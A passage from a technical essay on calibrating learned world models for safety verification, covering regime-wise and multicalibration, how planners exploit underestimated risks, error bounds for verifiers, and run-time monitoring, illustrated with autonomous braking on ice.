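The test also leaves out videos with no readable outcome, which is valid only if readability doesn't depend on the outcome. Sadeghi and colleagues think this holds for their scenes. It might not hold for collisions, because if a model often garbles crashes, the test would exclude mainly harmful outcomes. In the double-pendulum scene, no model produced more than three readable videos out of 32.

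Classifier-free guidance, which controls how strongly the prompt steers a video, affects both problems. In the one model that let users change this setting, lowering it produced a wider spread of outcomes but more unreadable videos.

Sadeghi (2026), in *Introducing CaliBench*, argues that a simulator which collapses to the most likely outcome will hide the rare dangerous events that engineers built it to find. The argument is sound for a model that never produces those events, but the benchmark doesn't include any harmful events. Sadeghi works at Odyssey, a company that develops world models, and none of Odyssey's models is among the six in the benchmark.

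### Where the results differ and which experiment is missing

Average and regime calibration stayed fairly close for neural networks on tables of personal data. The groups were defined by features that the networks received as inputs, and they contained many positive outcomes. For example, a group of 1,000 people, or 0.5 per cent of a dataset of 200,000, contains 370 positive cases if the outcome rate is 37 per cent, which is enough to learn from. If the outcome were a harm that affected one person in 1,000, the same group would contain one case, and a network that could learn the 37 per cent rate may miss the harm completely.

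Average and worst-group calibration diverged most clearly after corrections that used only the prediction. For example, isotonic regression on the decision tree and the correction without groups on PopQA both improved the average but left large errors in the worst group. Similarly, in the rainfall forecasts described earlier, the method with the slightly better average score did much worse in the tail. Recalibrating a world model on all its cases at once therefore can't be relied on to improve calibration within each regime.

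None of these studies tests a learned world model on a rare harm in regimes with a mass well below 1 per cent. Such an experiment is feasible in simulation. Researchers could train a world model on a million ordinary braking cases in a detailed driving simulator, which would stand in for the real world. The model would learn from camera images, since real cars don't receive a label for ice. Before seeing any results, the researchers would name regimes with masses from 1 per cent down to 0.01 per cent. They could then restart the simulator 10,000 times from the same state, varying what the cameras cannot see, to measure a risk of 0.01 to within about 0.002.

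The researchers would compare the error over all cases with the error in each regime, before and after multicalibration. The result would show how small a regime can become before a model calibrated on average fails there, and whether multicalibration still helps at that size. A second stage would need real vehicles on a test track, because the simulator may be wrong about ice. Ten regimes would take about 15,000 runs, at about 1,500 runs each for a risk near 0.01.

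## What calibrated regimes add to a safety guarantee

A verifier computes how likely harm is according to the world model. To turn that number into a claim about the real world, it needs a bound on how often the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple one. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, and that a policy provably satisfies the specification in the model over those steps. The policy then satisfies it in the real world with probability at least

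$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

For 1,000 steps, this is 0.999 if $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, but only 0.37 if $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand.

The formula multiplies the chance that the model is right at the first step by the chance that it is right at the second, given that it was right at the first, and so on. Each factor must be at least $1-\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ has to bound the error rate in the states that the policy has reached by each step. The average error rate over logged states can be lower. Suppose the model is wrong in 1 per cent of steps on ice and never elsewhere, and ice makes up 1 per cent of the log. The average error rate is then 0.0001, and using this as $\varepsilon$ gives a guarantee of 0.99 over 100 steps. But if a policy stays on ice for all 100 steps and the errors are independent, the chance that the model is right throughout is only 0.37.

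If the model gives probabilities, $\varepsilon$ can be the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. Data alone cannot bound that distance at every state. Calibration on regimes is weaker, but a developer can test it.

### Why planners seek out underestimated risks

In the braking log, 1 per cent of cases are on ice, and the model that predicts 0.01 everywhere is right on average. Now suppose a new policy spends half its time on ice. Its true violation rate is

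$$0.5\times0.208+0.5\times0.008=0.108,$$

but the model still predicts 0.01. If the surface varies independently from stop to stop, the verifier computes a 90 per cent chance of ten stops without a violation, and the true chance is 32 per cent.

A planner can easily produce such a policy, because this model gives it no reason to avoid an icy shortcut. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's main corridor discovers a shortcut. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the forklifts that use it never appeared in the training data.

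Choosing the route with the lowest predicted risk has the same effect even when no road is shorter. Suppose ten routes all have a true risk of 0.01, and the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.003. The lowest of the ten predictions is then about 0.0054 on average, so the planner understates the risk of its chosen route by almost half on average. With 100 routes, the lowest prediction averages about 0.0025, because large underestimates are more likely to occur among more predictions.

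*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) reports this pattern in an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among several options. On one dataset, the uncalibrated version overestimated the reward of the options it chose and underestimated the reward of the best ones. Recalibration raised the algorithm's total reward from 558 to 678, out of a possible 1,200. Ordinary recalibration can help here because it lowers predictions that are too optimistic on average. It would also correct the predictions for the ten routes, since routes with a predicted risk of 0.005 have a true risk of 0.01, but it would leave the braking model unchanged.

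### What a verifier may conclude

Suppose instead that the average prediction equals the frequency of harm on every regime, and that the regimes don't overlap. Let $q_R$ be the share of a new policy's cases that fall in regime $R$. If the policy changes only these shares, and the cases within each regime stay the same on average, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]=\sum_R q_R\,\mathbb{E}[f\mid R]=\sum_R q_R\,\mathbb{E}[f^*\mid R]=\Pr_\pi[Y=1].$$

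The predicted rate of harm is therefore right for every such policy, including untried ones. A model that predicts 0.208 on ice and 0.008 on dry road predicts 0.108 for a policy that spends half its time on each. Calibration on average does not guarantee that predictions for new policies are right.

With a tolerance, the error depends on how far the policy moves from the log. If the bias within regime $R$ is at most $b_R$, the error in the predicted rate is at most $\sum_R q_R b_R$, which never exceeds the largest $b_R$. But if the developer has only a mass-weighted tolerance $\alpha$, the bias in a regime of mass $\gamma_R$ can be as large as $\alpha/\gamma_R$, and the bound becomes

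$$\alpha\sum_R\frac{q_R}{\gamma_R}.$$

For the policy that spends half its time on ice, the sum is 0.5/0.01 + 0.5/0.99, or about 50. A tolerance of 0.001 therefore allows an error of 0.05 in the predicted rate.

The shares $q_R$ must also be correct. A model could have the right risk on both surfaces but predict that a route is 99 per cent dry when half of it is icy. The verifier would then again compute a violation rate of 0.01. To prevent this, the developer can treat "the next stop is on ice" as another yes-or-no event and audit its predicted probability.

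### Fixed weights and choices based on predictions

The same argument works for overlapping regimes. Let $w(x)$ be the number of times as often the new policy meets the case $x$ as the log does. The error in the predicted rate is $\mathbb{E}[w(x)(f(x)-f^*(x))]$, averaged over the log. If $w$ is a weighted sum of regime indicators, $w(x)=\sum_R c_R\mathbf{1}_{x\in R}$, this error is

$$\sum_R c_R\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{x\in R}\,(f(x)-f^*(x))\bigr].$$

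Multiaccuracy is sufficient because it makes every term zero. For the policy that spends half its time on ice, the weight is 0.505 everywhere, plus 49.495 on ice.

Multiaccuracy is not enough when the planner chooses cases by their predictions. Suppose a model predicts zero for half of the icy cases and 0.416 for the other half, in a pattern unrelated to the true risk. Its average on ice is 0.208, so it is multiaccurate there. But a planner that brakes on ice only where the prediction is zero still meets a risk of 0.208. The weight now has the form $g(x)u(f(x))$, where $g$ is the indicator of a regime and $u$ depends on the prediction, and the error is

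$$\sum_v u(v)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[g(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=v\}\,(v-f^*(x))\bigr].$$

Multicalibration makes every term of this sum zero.

Even this guarantee can fail to hold for a planner that compares several actions. Suppose the model always predicts a risk of 0.05 for swerving. The true risk of swerving is 0.02 in states where the predicted risk of braking is 0.01, and 0.08 in states where the predicted risk of braking is 0.09. If the two kinds of state are equally common, the predictions for swerving are calibrated. But the planner swerves only when the predicted risk of braking is higher, so the true risk when it swerves is 0.08. The developer can detect this error by adding "the action the planner prefers" to the family, which combines decision calibration with calibration on regimes. Correcting the model may change which action the planner prefers, so the developer has to repeat the test.

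### Universal adaptability

In *Universal adaptability*, Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) derived this link between regimes and reweighting for surveys and medical studies. A researcher has outcomes for a source population, such as the patients of one hospital, and wants the average outcome in a target population with a different mix of people. The usual method reweights the source data, as in importance sampling, but it needs new weights for each target. Alternatively, the researcher can train one predictor on the source data and average its predictions over the target population.

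A predictor is universally adaptable if this average is nearly as accurate as reweighting for every target. Kim and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor has this property when the family contains the possible weights. Its error exceeds that of reweighting by at most the tolerance plus a term for how badly the family's weights fit the true shift. They explain in a footnote that "multicalibration" in the main theorem means multiaccuracy. *HappyMap* (2023) extends the approach from averages to predictions and measures of uncertainty. Ye and Li prove that a predictor can remain multicalibrated on the target.

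In a test on two American health surveys, 27.7 per cent of people in the source survey died within 15 years, compared with 17.6 per cent in the target survey. A random forest trained on the source missed the target's death rate by 1.1 percentage points, a multicalibrated version by 0.5 and a standard reweighting by 2.4. Multicalibration therefore handled the change in population well overall, but its results varied by subgroup. Among people over 75, it increased the error from 0.5 to 2.2 points. Among people aged 18 to 24, it reduced the error from 6.0 to 1.8 points, but deaths were so rare in this group (2.2 per cent) that the remaining error was still about 80 per cent of the true rate.

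A second test shows that the choice of family matters. Kim and colleagues created artificial shifts in voting data using logistic formulas and decision trees. A predictor corrected with decision trees had low error under the tree-based shift but considerable error under the logistic shifts. For a world model, the logged data are the source and the cases under the new policy are the target, so the family has to describe how planners are likely to change the mix of cases.

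### Outcome indistinguishability and omniprediction

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) states the guarantee another way, as a limit on how well tests can tell the model's outcomes from real ones. In its setup, an auditor receives a case with either its real outcome or one drawn at random using the model's predicted probability, then applies a yes-or-no test. The model is outcome indistinguishable, up to $\varepsilon$, if the probability of a yes differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between real and drawn outcomes for every test in a chosen family.

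For instance, one test flags braking cases that were on ice and ended in a violation. It flags 0.208 per cent of braking cases when the outcomes are real, but only 0.01 per cent when they are drawn from the model that predicts 0.01 everywhere. The difference is 0.00198, so the model fails if $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 but passes if $\varepsilon$ is 0.002.

Dwork and colleagues define four levels by how much of the model the auditor can see:

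- **Outcomes only.** The auditor sees no predictions. This level is equivalent to multiaccuracy, for closely related families of tests and regimes.
- **The prediction for each case.** This level is equivalent to multicalibration in the same sense.
- **Any prediction the auditor asks for.** The auditor can also query the model on cases outside the sample.
- **The model's code.** The auditor can read the full program.

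A planner's behaviour is also a test of this kind. If the family includes the event "the planner accepts this action and harm follows", the rate the verifier computes for that event is within $\varepsilon$ of the real one, over the logged mix of cases. A planner that compares braking with swerving needs predictions about actions the car did not take, so its test belongs to the third level. Models that pass such tests exist, but in the general construction their size grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon^2$. Dwork and colleagues prove, under plausible assumptions about computation, that no construction can avoid a steep increase at this level. They also conclude that auditors of risk scores should be able to query the model, not just read its past predictions.

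Multicalibrated models are also omnipredictors, which means users with different losses can all make nearly the best decisions from the same predictions. Suppose one operator considers a violation 20 times as bad as refusing to drive, and another considers it 200 times as bad. The first should drive when the predicted risk is below 0.05, and the second only when it is below 0.005.

Omniprediction has two weaknesses as a safety guarantee. It compares the loss with that of the best decision rule in a given class, which may itself be unsafe, and it averages over the logged cases. But it can require less data than multicalibration. According to Okoroafor, learning an omnipredictor can take about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ cases, multiplied by a factor for the complexity of the losses, compared with $\varepsilon^{-3}$ for multicalibration. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ and ignoring that factor, this is 10,000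 cases instead of a million. The guarantees that need less data do not directly yield multicalibration, so a developer who has to state the risk on ice cannot rely on them.

### Calibrated dynamics and the value of a policy

Theorem 1 of Malik and colleagues seems to make regimes unnecessary. They claim that in a system with finitely many states, a policy has the same value under the true dynamics as under any calibrated model of them. The value is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. If the reward is −1 for each violation and zero otherwise, a calibrated model would therefore give the correct expected discounted harm.

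The proof defines calibration over the states and actions that the evaluated policy itself visits in the long run. The model must therefore be calibrated on data from that policy, or on data with the same mix of cases. The braking model is calibrated on the log, which has a different mix from the policy that spends half its time on ice. The theorem does not apply to that policy, so the model's errors about it do not contradict the theorem.

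The proof works because the policy's long-run mix of states stays the same from one step to the next. A calibrated model, averaged over that mix, predicts each next state as often as it occurs, so the mix also stays the same under the model and the average reward is right. Even a model that ignores the current state and action, and always predicts the long-run mix, would satisfy the theorem's conditions. It would give the right value for that policy but could not help a planner find a better one.

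Their algorithm reduces the problem by repeatedly running the agent, adding the new data to the old, and retraining and recalibrating the model. Later data come from policies closer to the final one, but the recalibration still uses data from all the policies so far. The agent also has to run each new policy before the model is calibrated for it, which may be unacceptable if the policy is dangerous.

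In a simulation of orders for the 100 best-selling items in an Ecuadorian supermarket chain, recalibrating the demand forecasts reduced the combined number of wasted and missing items from 20,506 to 16,793. However, the simulation took demand from historical sales, which the agent's orders could not change, so it did not test the forecasts under the kind of shift that a planner causes when it chooses which roads to drive on.

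### Policies and changes that the guarantee does not cover

A model calibrated on a regime stays calibrated there if a policy only changes how often it enters the regime, but may not if the policy also changes what it does there. Suppose a developer has audited the model only on ice and dry road, and it correctly predicts an average risk of 0.208 on ice. In the four-cell example, the true risk is 0.108 on icy days and 0.308 on icy nights, so a policy that drives on ice only at night faces about 1.5 times the predicted risk. A policy that brakes harder on ice than the logged drivers did causes the same kind of error if the regime averages over gentle and hard braking.

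The derivation also assumes that the risk at each $x$ stays the same. Kim and colleagues state this assumption for their populations. It fails if the tyres wear out and $x$ does not include their condition, or if other drivers change how they behave around autonomous cars.

It can also fail in an unchanged environment if the logged drivers knew something that the log leaves out. Suppose people who notice black ice brake gently, and the car has no sensor for ice. The logged cases of hard braking then come mostly from roads where the driver saw no ice. A planner that brakes hard on every road will face a higher risk than the log shows for the same recorded state and action. No family of regimes defined by $x$ can reveal this error before the planner is in use. Testing hard braking on a random sample of roads would reveal it, but could cause harm.

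### Margins, monitoring and barred regimes

A developer can respond to these gaps by adding a margin to the prediction in each regime, for example by using the upper confidence limit on the rate of harm. In the log of 100,000 cases, this limit is about 0.23 on ice and 0.0086 on dry road. For the policy that spends half its time on ice, the bound is then about 0.12, slightly above the true rate of 0.108. Margins also make the planner less likely to favor states whose risk is underestimated, because they are widest where data are scarce. A regime with two violations in ten cases would get a predicted risk of 0.56, and a planner would avoid it where possible. But these margins cover only sampling error, not variation within a regime. The risk on icy nights is 0.308, well above the limit of 0.23 for ice as a whole.

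*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) describes a more cautious planner. Its model returns a set of possible next states, and the planner assumes the worst of them. Thomas and colleagues call the model calibrated if the set contains the true next state for every state and action. If the model is calibrated, and an accident always happens within a fixed number of steps once it is unavoidable, the planner picks a safe action whenever some action has a high enough worst-case value. Data alone cannot certify this kind of calibration, because it must hold in every state. Thomas and colleagues expect that, far from the data, the sets may have to be so large that no action qualifies. Their practical algorithm averages over several models, because planning for the worst case was apparently too cautious and hindered exploration.

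Monitoring during operation can show when a policy has moved away from the assumed mix of regimes. Dalrymple and colleagues want the relevant parts of a world model to be open to audit or monitoring at run time. If the verifier assumed that 1 per cent of stops would be on ice and monitoring shows that 10 per cent are, the expected violation rate rises from 0.01 to 0.028. The system can correct this estimate before any violation occurs, because it only has to count regimes. In a research agenda without experiments, Delgrange goes further and proposes a verifier that tracks how safely the policy meets its specification and, when the margin gets too small, rejects risky updates or collects more data.

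Counting regimes cannot detect a change in risk within a regime. The monitor needs outcomes to detect that, and rare harms provide few. A doubling of the violation rate on ice from 0.208 would show up within a few dozen stops, but detecting a doubling for a harm that occurs once in 10,000 cases would take on the order of 100,000 cases.

The strictest response is to bar the system from regimes that nobody has audited. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something similar for models based on physics, where the specification would also require the system to stay within the domain in which the theories are known to be accurate. The total risk then satisfies

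$$\Pr[\text{harm}]\le\Pr[\text{harm while inside the audited regimes}]+\Pr[\text{leaving them}].$$

The world model also predicts the probability of leaving the audited regimes, so that prediction needs an audit too. It is usually easier to check than the probability of harm, because departures are more common. If the car strays onto ice on one trip in 1,000, a log of 100,000 trips contains about 100 departures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20 per cent. However, the bound treats every departure as harmful. A developer who wants to show that harm occurs on fewer than one trip in a million would have to keep departures below that rate too, or collect enough data outside the audited regimes to show that most departures end safely.

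The best response to a regime depends mainly on how much data the developer has from it. If there are a few hundred cases, adding a margin keeps the regime usable but reduces performance somewhat. Without any cases, the only justifiable margin is close to 1, which in effect bars the system from that regime.
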